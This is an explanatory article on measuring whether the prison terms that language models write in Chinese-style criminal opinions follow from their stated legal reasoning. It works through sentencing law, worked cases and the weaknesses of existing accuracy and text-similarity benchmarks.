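# Consistency between stated legal reasoning and the sentence a language model outputs, and how to measure it

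## What it means for a sentence to follow from its stated reasons

Given the facts of a criminal case, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can write an opinion like a court's. The opinion names the offence, cites articles of the criminal code, lists the circumstances that count for and against the defendant, and ends with a prison term. In a court's opinion, the term should follow from the reasons, and readers will tend to assume that it does in a model's opinion too.

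Whether a model's sentence follows from its stated reasons needs checking, partly because most work in legal AI has treated the two as separate problems. Some systems generated the court's reasoning, and others predicted the length of the sentence directly from the facts. *LegalChainReasoner* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argued that this separation often produces sentences that don't fit the reasoning, and proposed a single task in which one system writes the whole opinion. But a model that writes both parts can still make them inconsistent, for example by producing a fluent paragraph about the defendant's remorse and then a term near the legal maximum.

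An opinion is consistent if its sentence lies within what its stated reasoning supports, whether or not that reasoning is right. The stated reasoning consists of the charge, the legal provisions, the level of seriousness and the factors that the opinion gives as grounds for the sentence. A judge or defence lawyer who receives a draft opinion can check these grounds against the case file, but the check is of little use if the sentence does not depend on them.

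Most of the published experiments use Chinese criminal cases, probably because so many are public. In late 2013, China's Supreme People's Court issued regulations requiring courts at every level to put most of their verdicts online (Roberts and Pei, 2015, *Structuring Judicial Discretion in China*). CAIL2018, the dataset researchers use most often for predicting Chinese judgments, contains 2.6 million criminal cases (Wu, *Reducing Judicial Inconsistency through AI*). So in practice, what a set of reasons supports is mostly a question of Chinese sentencing law.

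### From the charge to the term

A sentencing court starts with the charge and then decides how serious the offence was within it. The criminal code sets a minimum and maximum sentence for each level of seriousness, known as the statutory range. Article 263 of China's Criminal Law divides robbery into two levels. Ordinary robbery carries three to ten years in prison. Robbery with one of the listed grave circumstances, such as the use of a firearm or the death of a victim, carries ten years or more, up to the death penalty.

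Since 2014, Chinese judges have used national guidelines to choose a sentence within these wide ranges, following three steps that Roberts and Pei describe. The judge first picks a starting point based only on the elements of the offence. The judge then raises it to a base sentence to reflect further facts of the crime, such as the amount of money, the number of counts and the harm done. Last, the judge adjusts the base sentence for aggravating factors (circumstances the law treats as reasons for a heavier sentence) and mitigating factors (reasons for a lighter one), and checks the result against the statutory range and the case as a whole. The judge applies a few factors, including the defendant's youth and a minor role in a joint crime, before the others. Luo Sha 罗 (2021), reporting for the news agency Xinhua, described a revised version of the guidelines in force from 1 July 2021. It covers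 23 common offences, including robbery, and keeps the starting point and the base sentence.

In simplified form the last step is a sum. If *B* is the base sentence, *a* the total increase for aggravating factors and *m* the total reduction for mitigating factors, the final term is

*T* = *B* + *a* − *m*.

The guidelines express most adjustments as percentages of the base sentence, but the simple form is enough to show what a reader of an opinion knows. The reader always knows *T*, but whether they also know *B*, *a* and *m* depends on the country.

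In England and Wales, an official body called the Sentencing Council writes a separate guideline for each type of offence. The judge chooses an offence category based on the offender's culpability and the harm, then uses the starting point and range for that category. Except for guilty pleas, the guidelines list factors without saying how much weight each should get. But the judge must follow the guidelines and give reasons, and Roberts and Pei observe that judgments there more often explain how each factor affected the term. If a judge records a reduction of one quarter for a guilty plea, the Court of Appeal can compare that figure with the guideline.

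In China, by contrast, sentencing guidelines bind all courts and assign numbers to individual factors, but judgments rarely show the judge's arithmetic. Roberts and Pei reported that, when the 2014 guidelines were in force, Chinese judges did not have to give reasons for the sentence. In one of their examples, a man named Wang was convicted of intentional injury. The court noted that he had confessed, pleaded guilty and played a lesser role. It then cited the articles and imposed ten months, without disclosing a starting point, a base sentence or the weight of any of the three factors. Five central bodies have since revised the rules on sentencing procedure, and China Daily's *China issues revised guideline on penalty measurement procedures* reports that defendants and victims may now propose a sentence and explain why.

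The US federal system uses a table that combines the seriousness of the offence with the offender's criminal record to give a narrow sentencing range, such as 37 to 46 months. Peng Wenhua's study of English sentencing, *英国诉权化量刑模式的发展演变及其启示*, points out that these guidelines are no longer mandatory, so a federal judge may sentence outside the range. Section 3553(c) of title 18 of the US Code still requires the judge to state reasons in open court, and to give specific reasons for a term outside the range.

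A consistency test therefore has more to check in England than in China. An English judge's remarks may contain most of the calculation, while a Chinese opinion usually gives only the final sentence and whether each factor raised or lowered it. A language model trained on such Chinese opinions will leave out the rest of the calculation too.

### Lighter punishment and punishment below the minimum

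Chinese law separates two kinds of leniency that English tends to blur. Lighter punishment (从轻) is a milder sentence within the statutory range, while 减轻 is a sentence below the statutory minimum. China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) translates 减轻 as "mitigated punishment", which is awkward because many factors that are ordinarily called mitigating don't permit a sentence below the minimum.

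In the ordinary case, Article 62 requires the court to stay within the statutory range when the circumstances call for heavier or lighter punishment. Jiang Tao 姜 (2024), in *行贿罪从重处罚情节的规范适用*, an article on aggravating factors in bribery, likewise explains "heavier" in the general part of the code as choosing a more severe penalty or a longer term within the legal limits. A punishment is heavier if it is more severe than the one the offender would otherwise have received, so a 50-month term for armed robbery can be heavier even though it is far below the middle of the range.

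Article 63 governs sentences below the minimum. Where the law provides for such a reduction, the court must sentence below the minimum, and if the offence has several ranges, the sentence must fall within the next range down. For aggravated robbery, that range is three to ten years. Ordinary robbery has no lower range, so the reduced sentence can be any lawful term under three years. A court without a statutory ground can go below the minimum only with the approval of the Supreme People's Court. Cheng Shaoyan 程 (2020), in *特别减轻处罚制度多维探析*, found that courts seldom use this procedure and reserve it for cases where the minimum penalty is grossly disproportionate to the crime.

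Whether a sentence can fall below the minimum depends on which mitigating factor the court has named. Under Article 67, an offender who surrenders voluntarily may receive a sentence inside the range or below it. An offender who merely confesses after arrest may receive a lighter sentence, but one below the minimum only if the confession averted an especially serious consequence. Article 27 requires the court to give accomplices, meaning people who played a secondary or supporting role in a joint crime, a lighter sentence, a sentence below the minimum, or no punishment. A sentence of 30 months for ordinary robbery is therefore unlawful if the only mitigating factor is a confession that averted no such consequence, but possible if the court finds that the defendant was an accomplice. One of the models that Shi and colleagues tested produced a 30-month sentence under Article 27. A checker that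 tests only whether the sentence is inside the range would wrongly flag such an opinion.

### One robbery, one opinion, many possible terms

Shi and colleagues reproduce a real court opinion that is short enough to work through in full. On the night of 2 January 2012, the defendant and two other men drove to a petrol station. They wore masks, carried knives and tools, threatened the staff, and took a little over 300 yuan. Around one in the morning they did the same at another station, where they took a little over 1,000 yuan, and they spent the money.

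The court convicted the defendant of robbery under Article 263. It also cited Article 25(1), on joint crimes, and Articles 52 and 53, on fines. It named one aggravating factor, that he had robbed with weapons, and one mitigating factor, that he voluntarily admitted guilt in court. It sentenced him to 42 months.

The range for these reasons is 36 to 120 months. "Armed" here means knives and tools, whereas the circumstance that raises the sentence for robbery to ten years or more is the use of firearms. The men also committed two robberies, fewer than the three that Roberts and Pei give as the threshold for repeated robbery. The admission of guilt allowed the court to give a lighter sentence within the range, but not one below 36 months. The opinion is consistent because the sentence of 42 months is six months above that minimum.

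The opinion would have been just as consistent with many other numbers, because the court stated only *T* and the directions of *a* and *m*. To use invented figures, the court may have started from a base sentence of 38 months, added seven for the weapons and subtracted three for the admission, or it may have started from 44, added two and subtracted four. Both come to 42 months, but the defendant ends up above the base sentence in the first case and below it in the second, and the opinion reads the same either way. Zhou Guangquan 周 (2010), in *量刑程序改革的实体法支撑*, defends as broadly sound an overall judgment in which opposing factors offset one another. That may well be good sentencing practice, but it also means that when factors point in opposite directions, a reader cannot tell from them alone which way the term should have moved.

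The same reasons could not support a term of 30 or 130 months, because both fall outside the sentencing range. They could support 48 or 60 months, and Shi and colleagues accepted both as consistent in models' opinions on this case. A term of 115 months is within the range but looks badly disproportionate for two robberies that brought in some 1,300 yuan, with no mention of anyone hurt. Article 61 of the Criminal Law provides a basis for objecting to such a term, since it requires the sentence to reflect the facts, the nature and circumstances of the crime and the harm to society, but the law doesn't specify how long a term must be for the objection to succeed. The 2014 guidelines put the starting point for an offender without earlier robbery convictions at three to six years, but as Roberts and Pei point out, the final sentence could still be as high as ten years.

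The implied range, meaning the set of terms that an opinion's stated reasoning would permit, therefore has a clear minimum in this case but an unclear upper end. This uncertainty does not seem to result merely from one badly explained judgment. In a later article, *量刑的实践及其未来走向*, Zhou 周 (2020) argues that the punishment an offender deserves is a range, not a point, and therefore doubts that prosecutors can recommend exact terms. If Zhou is right, a score that treats only one term as correct for a given set of reasons is more precise than the law.

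### Accuracy, faithfulness, repeatability and equal treatment

Consistency is easy to confuse with several other things that people want from a sentencing model. Each can be present without it.

Accuracy measures how close the model's sentence is to the one the court imposed. Suppose a model describes the petrol-station robbery as a robbery with firearms and then outputs 42 months, which matches the court's sentence. Its error is zero, but its sentence is inconsistent with its stated reasons because robbery with firearms starts at 120 months. A model that states the court's reasons and outputs 60 months is off by 18 months, but its sentence is consistent with those reasons. Neither accuracy nor consistency guarantees a just sentence. *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路* (Wang Yijue 王, 2025) notes that a precise prediction does not necessarily yield a fair result.

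The stated reasons are faithful if they actually led the model to its sentence. For example, a model might have learned that 42 months is a common term for robbery and output it whatever else the case contains. It may still write a paragraph about weapons and an admission of guilt. Since 42 months fits those reasons, the opinion is consistent, but the reasons are unfaithful because they had no part in producing the number. A reader cannot detect this from the opinion alone. Detecting it takes an intervention, such as removing the weapons from the facts and running the model again.

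Repeatability means getting the same answer on repeated runs. *The Lawyer That Never Thinks* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, all now well out of date, on bar-exam questions and reasoning puzzles, twelve times each over 30 days. Its test-retest score is the proportion of identical responses. One puzzle asks for the probability that a person with a positive test result has a disease, and the right answer is about 3 percent. GPT-3.5 answered 25 percent and then 54 percent. GPT-4 answered 25 percent and then 26 percent, so its answers were nearly the same but about eight times too high. A sentencing model could fail in a milder way, giving 42 months on one run and 54 on the next for the same stated reasons. Both sentences would be consistent with those reasons, but a defendant would still have cause to complain about the difference.

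That complaint is close to one about equal treatment, which compares different cases. Wu gives the example of two thefts of electric bicycles. One thief took a bicycle worth 1,860 yuan and received five months and a fine of 2,000 yuan. The other took one worth 2,071 yuan and received six months and a fine of 4,000 yuan. The slightly higher value might explain the extra month of prison time, but the doubled fine is harder to defend. Still, each sentence could follow from the reasons its own court gave. Human courts also show this variation on a larger scale. Wu Yuhao 吴 (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, studied nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for five offences and found that the identity of the judge explained between 5 and 11 percent of the differences in sentence. Most judges stayed near the collective norm, and a few departed from it markedly. A model trained on such judgments learns from sentences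 that the stated reasons do not fully determine.

### How a sentence and its reasons can come apart

Some forms of inconsistency take more knowledge to detect than others. The examples below are invented and use ordinary robbery, which has a sentencing range of 36 to 120 months.

| Mismatch | Example | What a reader needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Term outside the range | 30 months, with an admission in court as the only mitigating factor | The range, and the grounds for going below it |
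| Term pointing the wrong way | Exactly 36 months, with the use of weapons as the only factor | The range if the term sits on its edge; otherwise the base sentence |
| Adjustment too large or too small | A base sentence of 60 months, cut to 36 for an admission in court | The base sentence and the permitted size of each adjustment |
| Factor stated and then ignored | A base sentence of 48 months, a mitigating factor that the court accepts, and a final term of 48 | The base sentence, or a second run without the factor |
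| Factor counted twice | Threats that establish the robbery and then also raise the term | The legal elements of the offence |
| Provision that does not match the conduct | Article 263(4), on repeated robbery or robbery of a huge sum, for one robbery of 300 yuan | The text of the provision |

If an opinion applies only aggravating factors, the final term must exceed the base sentence. The base sentence cannot be below the minimum of the range, so a term equal to the minimum contradicts the stated factors. Likewise, a term equal to the maximum contradicts an opinion that applies only mitigating factors. For any term between the minimum and maximum, we can't prove that the adjustment went in the wrong direction unless the opinion discloses its base sentence. For example, 40 months with a single aggravating factor is consistent if the base sentence was 37 months.

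It is even harder to tell whether the size of an adjustment follows from the stated reasons. Roberts and Pei describe a Beijing appeal in which the court cut a sentence from 36 months to 33, or about 8 percent, because the defendant had surrendered voluntarily. The guidelines allowed a reduction of up to 40 percent. The court did not explain its figure, so the small reduction might be an error or might reflect something about the surrender. Readers could at least calculate the reduction, because the appeal left a sentence from before the adjustment and one from after it. A single opinion normally gives only the later figure, so in most opinions readers cannot distinguish a factor the court ignored from one it gave little weight.

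Detecting double counting requires knowing which facts define the offence. Jiang 姜 states that the same circumstance may not serve both as an element of the offence and as a ground for adjusting the sentence. Violence or threats are part of the definition of robbery, so they cannot also aggravate it, but weapons are not, so the petrol-station court could count them. A factor can also enter the sentence twice under different names, as when an opinion lists a confession, an admission in court and a good attitude, and all three refer to one statement by the defendant. Macau has its own legal system, but its Court of Second Instance recognised both forms of the error in 澳門特別行政區中級法院's *第1049/2020號(刑事上訴案)* (2020), a drug case. The defendant objected that the lower court had counted the number of sales twice. The court disagreed because a single intentional sale is enough for the offence, which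 left the number of sales available for sentencing. A program that flags every fact that appears twice in an opinion would have reported an error where the court found none.

Consistency is harder to define when an opinion cites a provision that does not match the conduct it describes. Another of the models' opinions in the petrol-station case imposes 120 months under Article 263(4), where the range starts at 120 months. The sentence fits that range, but the range for the conduct described ends at 120 months. Under that second range, the defendant received the maximum despite an admission of guilt that should have made the sentence lighter. Both the provision and the conduct are part of the stated reasoning, so anyone who builds a score has to decide which to check the sentence against, and the same opinion can pass or fail depending on that choice.

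## What accuracy and text similarity miss

Researchers mostly score a generated opinion by comparing it with the one the real court wrote. They mostly don't check the sentence against the generated opinion's own reasons, so they haven't had to choose between the provision and the conduct. Some scores measure the gap between the two prison terms, and others measure how similar the two texts are. Newer benchmarks (shared sets of test cases) compare the two opinions part by part.

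### Scoring the prison term

Let *g* be the generated term and *t* the term the court imposed, both in months. The simplest measure is the mean absolute error, which averages the gap between them over all *N* cases:

mean absolute error = (1/*N*) Σ |*g* − *t*|.

It is easy to read because its unit is months, but four extra months count the same on a six-month sentence as on a ten-year one. The other common measures therefore scale the gap to the length of the sentence. Su, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JuDGE*, a benchmark of Chinese criminal judgments, used

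penalty score = 1 − |*g* − *t*| / max(*g*, *t*),

which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the terms move apart. Wu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *JUSTICE*, adopted the same formula. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, used an exponential score, a form of which also served to train their model:

exponential score = exp(−3 |*g* − *t*| / *t*).

The constant 3 controls how quickly the score falls as the relative error grows. The last measure is the log distance,

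log distance = |ln(1 + *g*) − ln(1 + *t*)|,

which depends roughly on the ratio of the two terms and is 0 for a perfect match. *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018) describes its use in a competition on predicting Chinese judgments, and Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, took it from there.

In the petrol-station robbery, the court imposed 42 months. A model that outputs 48 months is off by 6 months, which gives a penalty score of 0.875, an exponential score of about 0.65 and a log distance of about 0.13. The table includes two other terms for comparison.

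| Measure | Perfect match | 48 months | 30 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, in months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Penalty score | 1 | 0.875 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Exponential score | 1 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Log distance | 0 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

All four measures rate 30 months as better than 60. But given the court's own reasons, 30 months is unlawful and 60 months is consistent. The formulas use only the two sentence lengths, so they cannot reflect this difference.

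Some benchmarks penalise errors even less. The CAIL2018 competition awarded marks in steps based on the log distance, with full marks for any distance up to 0.2, according to *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022). For a true term of 42 months, any answer from 35 to 51 months gets full marks, although 35 is below the minimum. LawBench, another Chinese benchmark, divides the log distance by the logarithm of 216 and subtracts the result from 1, a formula that *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) still uses. For the same true term, an answer of 48 months scores 0.98 and one of 120 months scores 0.81, so a model can do well on LawBench with sentences that belong to a different level of the offence.

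### The right term for the wrong reasons

Accuracy and consistency can combine in four ways. The short opinions below are invented variations on the petrol-station case.

| | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Right term | "This was ordinary robbery. The weapons call for a heavier sentence and the admission of guilt for a lighter one. 42 months." | "The robbery caused a death. The defendant admitted guilt in court. 42 months." |
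| Wrong term | "This was ordinary robbery. The weapons call for a heavier sentence and the admission of guilt for a lighter one. 60 months." | "This was ordinary robbery. The only mitigating factor is the admission of guilt in court. 30 months." |

The opinion with the death ends 78 months below the minimum for aggravated robbery, but it gets a perfect score on all four measures.

The opinion that includes the death might also do well on the other standard scores. Su and colleagues also compare the charges and cited articles with those in the real judgment, using F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it found. The opinion names the right charge, and it could cite the same articles as the court, since Article 263 covers both levels of robbery.

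There is some evidence that models can reach accurate terms without sound reasoning. Chang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *PL-CA*, point out that descriptions of criminal cases often include the sentence the prosecution recommended, so a model can score well by copying it. They removed the prosecution's claims from the facts before testing. (Their own score for prison terms needs care. The published formula gives 0.5 for a perfect match, so the 43 percent they report for GPT-4o is much closer to the maximum than it looks.)

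The same problem affects training. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) argues that rewarding a model only for the right outcome gives no useful signal when the outcome is right and the reasoning is wrong. It adds a second reward for identifying the sentencing factors and uses a weighted sum of the two as the total. This should help the model identify the factors, but it can earn both rewards even if the prison term it outputs doesn't depend on the factors it has identified.

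JUSTICE predicts the prison term before it writes the reasons. The system first retrieves statutes and a similar past case. One model then predicts the articles, charge, prison term and fine, and a second model writes the opinion around that prediction. Wu and colleagues chose this order because human judges form a preliminary view before they write. The prison terms were more accurate as a result. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now dated model, their penalty score was 0.709, compared with 0.677 for a baseline that also used retrieved statutes and cases but wrote the opinion directly. This gain in accuracy is not evidence that the written reasons produced the sentence.

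A score of 0.709 is also hard to interpret because, for a true term of 42 months, it could come from a generated term of about 30 months or about 59 months, and only the second fits the court's reasons.

An example from JUSTICE shows that a low score can be just as uninformative. A man and an accomplice broke into a home and stole jewellery. The court gave the man 6 months, citing his confession and the money he had returned with his family's help. The baseline opinion also convicted him of theft and cited the confession, but it mentioned the money only when ordering its return to the victim. It imposed 10 months, for a penalty score of 0.6. The baseline opinion gave less reason for leniency than the court did and imposed a longer sentence, so its sentence may well follow from its own reasons.

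If a model's opinion has the same charge, articles, factors and prison term as the court's, it is about as consistent as the court's. But papers report a separate average for each part. JUSTICE with Qwen2.5-7B reached an F1 of 0.968 for charges and 0.794 for articles, alongside the 0.709 for prison terms, and readers can't tell from these averages which errors occurred together in the same opinion.

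### Similar texts, different law

Text-similarity scores cover the reasoning as well as the outcome, but they can stay high when the prison term changes. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text and combines the two fractions into an F1 score. If we replace 42 with 130 in "The defendant committed armed robbery and must serve 42 months", nine of the ten words still match in order, and ROUGE-L is 0.9.

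BERTScore uses a language model to convert each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. It then pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities in both directions. A paraphrase can therefore score well even if it shares few words with the original. But prison terms of different lengths play the same role in similar sentences, so their representations are probably close as well.

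*ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much these scores can miss. The court convicted a man named Luo of theft under Article 264 for entering a home and stealing property worth 1,010,674 yuan. The generated opinion convicted him of fraud under Article 266 for deceiving others out of 1 million yuan. The two opinions describe different crimes but share a lot of formulaic legal language, and the generated one scored 0.6986 on ROUGE-L and 0.9058 on BERTScore.

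Neither excerpt includes a prison term, so the example shows that similarity scores can miss a wrong crime, but not how they respond to a wrong term. A wrong term probably affects the scores even less, because it makes up so little of the text. In ChJGBench, the reasoning and ruling of a real judgment together average about 715 Chinese characters, and a term of 42 months takes up five of them (三年六个月).

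In the JUSTICE experiments, too, prison terms became much less accurate while the text stayed nearly as similar to the real judgments. When Wu and colleagues removed the step that predicts the outcome, the penalty score for prison terms fell from 0.709 to 0.553. BERTScore fell only from 0.864 to 0.856 for the reasoning section and from 0.912 to 0.894 for the section containing the sentence.

Su and colleagues use BERTScore together with METEOR, which counts synonyms and paraphrases as matches, and call them a practical proxy where nobody has annotated the legal content. That seems fair for checking style and coverage, but they are a poor proxy for consistency because they too compare the generated text only with the court's text. An opinion that reasons differently from the court will score lower even if its sentence fits its own reasons.

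### Scoring the parts of an opinion separately

Hu and colleagues built ChJGBench partly to correct these faults. It contains 3,462 real Chinese judgments, of which 1,022 are criminal. A language model, Qwen3-Plus, extracts specific elements from each generated opinion, and fixed formulas score them against the real judgment. Criminal opinions get eight scores: cited articles, disputed issues, justification, charge, fine, repeat-offender status, mitigating factors and the main punishment. On the theft and fraud pair, the four scores that Hu and colleagues report average 0.125, which reflects the legal difference much better.

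None of the eight scores measures whether the sentence is consistent with the reasons given for it. The score for the main punishment applies the penalty formula to the generated and real terms. The score for mitigating factors records only whether the opinion recognises at least one, so a confession and a voluntary surrender count the same despite their different legal effects. Most of the nine tested models score above 0.95 on it. The score for cited articles compares article numbers without their subsections, so it would not distinguish ordinary from aggravated robbery.

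The justification score comes closest to measuring consistency. Qwen3-Plus lists the points where the opinion links a fact and a rule to a conclusion, then matches them with those in the real judgment. This would probably penalise the invented opinion about a death, but only because the court never mentioned a death. If the court had mentioned one, the same point would earn credit even with a sentence of 42 months. Under the matching instructions, a materially different rationale also can't earn full credit, even if it is plausible and leads to the same result.

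For civil and administrative cases, the benchmark's instructions for classifying the outcome tell Qwen3-Plus to follow the ruling if it conflicts with the court's reasons. That is sensible for identifying what the court ordered, but the program doesn't record the conflict.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest average on the criminal cases, at 0.801. It scored 0.974 for charges, 0.974 for mitigating factors, 0.738 for justification and 0.786 for the main punishment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.748 and 0.750 for punishment. A model could score low on punishment because it misjudged the case and sentenced accordingly, or because it understood the case but chose a term that doesn't fit. The scores don't distinguish between these faults, which need different remedies.

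### Scoring only the outcome

JusticeAxis consists of 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, with audio, images and text as evidence. Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three reference judgments for each case. One gives the court's actual decision, one applies the statute without regard to the circumstances, and one argues from unsupported legal grounds. A program finds the reference closest to each generated judgment, using the log distance between the two judgments' sentences plus a penalty if the kind of outcome differs.

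Tu and colleagues report results for 128 of the cases, shown below as percentages. Their own system, JusticeAgent, uses several copies of a model to establish the facts and then another to write the judgment.

| Model | Exact charge | Exact sentence | Closest to the court | Closest to rigid | Closest to unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 89.1 | 85.2 | 93.8 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.8 | 74.2 | 90.6 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
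| Grok 4.6 | 79.7 | 75.8 | 89.8 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.1 | 68.0 | 84.4 | 11.7 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.4 | 36.7 | 66.4 | 11.7 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47.7 | 28.9 | 54.7 | 14.8 | 30.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.8 | 18.0 | 34.4 | 20.3 | 45.3 |
| JusticeAgent with Qwen3.8-27B | 78.9 | 70.3 | 85.2 | 9.4 | 5.5 |

The gap between the four commercial models and the three open-weight ones is large, but with only 128 cases, the order among the best commercial models is less certain. Tu and colleagues conclude that the open-weight models tend to argue from grounds the record doesn't support, while the commercial models, when they are wrong, tend to fall back on the statute's default outcome.

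This conclusion about how models argue is based entirely on outcomes. Suppose the court imposed 42 months and the reference with unsupported grounds gives 24. A model that reasons carefully from the record and arrives at 28 months counts as unsupported, while one that invents its facts and arrives at 42 counts as agreeing with the court. The categories may still be right on average, but nobody has scored the reasoning to check. Across the fourteen systems tested, including several built on Qwen3.8-27B, the ranking by closeness to the court correlates at 0.98 with the ranking by charge accuracy, so the three references produce nearly the same ranking as charge accuracy alone.

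Tu and colleagues chose to have the reasoning "constrained rather than scored", so that a model gets no credit for fluent writing. Rewarding fluency is a reasonable worry, given how ROUGE-L and BERTScore behave. JusticeAgent applies the constraint by requiring every factual claim in the reasoning to match a finding that the system has already recorded, and the reasoning to cite a finding for each legal element of the offence. The system rewrites any judgment that fails. The rule seems to help, since the share of exactly correct sentences fell from 70.3 to 54.7 percent without it.

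But the constraint applies only inside JusticeAgent, so it did not limit the reasoning of the models tested on their own. It also covers only the facts and the charge, so two JusticeAgent judgments with identical reasoning would both satisfy it even if one ended in a sentence of 42 months and the other in 130.

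## Computing the term that the stated factors imply

JusticeAgent's constraint doesn't cover the sentence, but the Chinese guidelines make it possible to check that too. They give rules for calculating a prison term from a starting point and a list of factors, so a program can repeat the calculation with the factors an opinion names and compare the result with the opinion's sentence. The procedure below follows the steps of the guidelines and doesn't come from a published benchmark. Three published systems contain parts of it, though they aim to predict the court's sentence rather than to check whether an opinion's sentence matches its stated factors.

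### From an opinion to a range of terms

The program first extracts the charge, the facts that determine the level of seriousness, and every factor the court accepted. The charge and the level set the statutory range. The opinion usually shows whether each factor raises or lowers the sentence, but the factor's weight has to come from the guidelines, which mostly give a range. The 2014 guidelines, for example, allowed a reduction of up to 20 percent for a confession, so an opinion that mentions a confession but gives no figure is consistent with any reduction from just above zero to 20 percent.

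Because the weights are spans, the calculation produces a range of terms. Suppose the base sentence lies between *B*min and *B*max. Let *i* be the total increase and *r* the total reduction, as fractions of the base sentence, each with its own minimum and maximum. If we add the percentages, then

lowest term = *B*min × (1 + *i*min − *r*max)

highest term = *B*max × (1 + *i*max − *r*min).

The program raises any result below the statutory minimum to that minimum, unless a stated factor permits a lower sentence, and lowers any result above the maximum to the maximum. This gives the implied range. For an opinion that imposes *g* months,

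distance = max(0, lowest term − *g*, *g* − highest term).

The distance is 0 if the sentence is inside the implied range, and otherwise it is the number of months to the nearer end of the range. Dividing the distance by the number of months at that end would give a relative distance, which makes short and long sentences easier to compare.

### A fraud of 50,000 yuan

*Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* reproduces a case simple enough to calculate by hand. In September 2021, a man named Deng in Hunan province falsely claimed to have more than a thousand tons of timber for sale. He took a 50,000 yuan deposit from a buyer named Shi. After his arrest in December, Deng confessed and compensated Shi, who forgave him. The court convicted Deng of fraud and sentenced him to 36 months.

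Article 266 of the Criminal Law sets a term of up to three years for fraud involving a "large" amount, three to ten years for a "huge" amount, and ten years to life for an "especially huge" amount. It doesn't define these amounts, but under Hunan's rules 50,000 yuan is huge, so the statutory range is 36 to 120 months. The confession and the forgiveness favour a lighter sentence, but neither permits one below 36 months here.

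Hunan's guidelines allow a reduction of up to 40 percent for compensation with forgiveness. Adding up to 20 percent for the confession gives a total reduction of up to 60 percent. The court did not disclose its starting point, so we assume that the amount puts it between 36 and 48 months and that nothing else about the crime raises it. The lowest result is then 36 × 0.4 = 14.4 months, but the statutory minimum is 36. The court accepted two mitigating factors, so it must have reduced the sentence at least a little, and the implied range is 36 months to just under 48.

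The court's sentence of 36 months has a distance of 0. If a model gave the same reasons and imposed 72 months, its sentence would be 24 months too long. A check against the statutory range alone would not detect this, because 72 months is within three to ten years.

The result depends heavily on the assumed starting point, though. If we know nothing about it, the base sentence could be anywhere from 36 to 120 months, so the implied range grows to cover the whole statutory range and the sentence of 72 months passes. As in the petrol-station case, we can't infer the base sentence from the final term either. A base of 90 months, reduced by the full 60 percent, comes to 36, so the court could have started anywhere between 36 and 90.

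### Adding or multiplying the percentages

Reductions of 20 and 40 percent total 60 percent if we add them, but 52 percent if we apply them one after the other, because 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the base sentence remains.

With Deng's low starting point, both methods give a lowest term under 36 months, so the statutory minimum of 36 months applies either way. With a base sentence of 80 months, however, adding gives 32 months, which the minimum raises to 36, while multiplying gives 38.4. A sentence of 36 months would then be consistent if the factors are added, but 2.4 months too short if they are multiplied.

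For two factors with weights *a* and *b*, the two methods differ by *B* × *a* × *b*. Multiplying gives the longer term if the weights have the same sign, and the shorter term if they have opposite signs.

The guidelines combine the two methods. The court multiplies the base sentence by the few factors that come first, then adds up the percentages for the rest and adjusts the result by that total. To see how much this order matters, suppose the court had also reduced the sentence by 30 percent because it found that Deng was an accomplice. The table uses a base sentence of 48 months and the largest reductions for the other two factors.

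| Method | Calculation | Lowest term |
|---|---|---|
| Add all three reductions | 48 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.4) | 4.8 months |
| Apply the accomplice reduction first, then add the other two | 48 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.4) | 13.4 months |
| Multiply all three | 48 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 16.1 months |

The 36-month minimum no longer applies, because Article 27 lets the court sentence an accomplice below it. A sentence of 12 months would pass if we added the reductions, but it is 1.4 months too short if we apply them in the order the law sets and 4.1 months too short if we multiply them all. Adding them all can also produce absurd results, since one more reduction of 20 percent would bring the total to 110 percent and the prison term below zero.

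### Learning the weights from past judgments

Jin, Zheng and Guo (2025), in *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability*, wrote the legal order as a single equation for cases of intentional injury. They call it the saturated mechanistic sentencing model:

term = *S*[(*a* + *bx*₁ + *cx*₂ + *dx*₃ + *ex*₄) × Π(1 + *p*ᵢ*z*ᵢ) × (1 + Σ*q*ⱼ*v*ⱼ + *η*) + *ε*].

The first bracket is the base sentence, which is the starting point *a* plus a number of months for each victim. Here *x*₁ to *x*₄ are the numbers of victims with slight, minor, serious and fatal injuries. Each *z* is 1 if a factor that the law puts first is present and 0 if it isn't, and *p* is that factor's weight. A reduction of 30 percent means *p* = −0.3. Similarly, each *v* shows whether one of the other factors is present, and *q* is its weight. The equation adds the weights of these other factors.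 Influences that are not on the list go into *η*, and random variation goes into *ε*. *S* moves any result outside the statutory range to the nearer end of that range, which is what "saturated" refers to.

In an invented example, a defendant is sentenced for a serious injury with a starting point of 48 months, and a second victim's minor injury adds four months. The defendant was an accomplice, which reduces the sentence by 30 percent, and other factors reduce it by a further 10 percent in total. The equation gives (48 + 4) × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 32.8 months before *S* applies. Jin and colleagues set the limits for serious injury at 36 and 120 months in their experiments, so *S* raises the result to 36 months. A checker would have to lower the 36-month limit for an accomplice.

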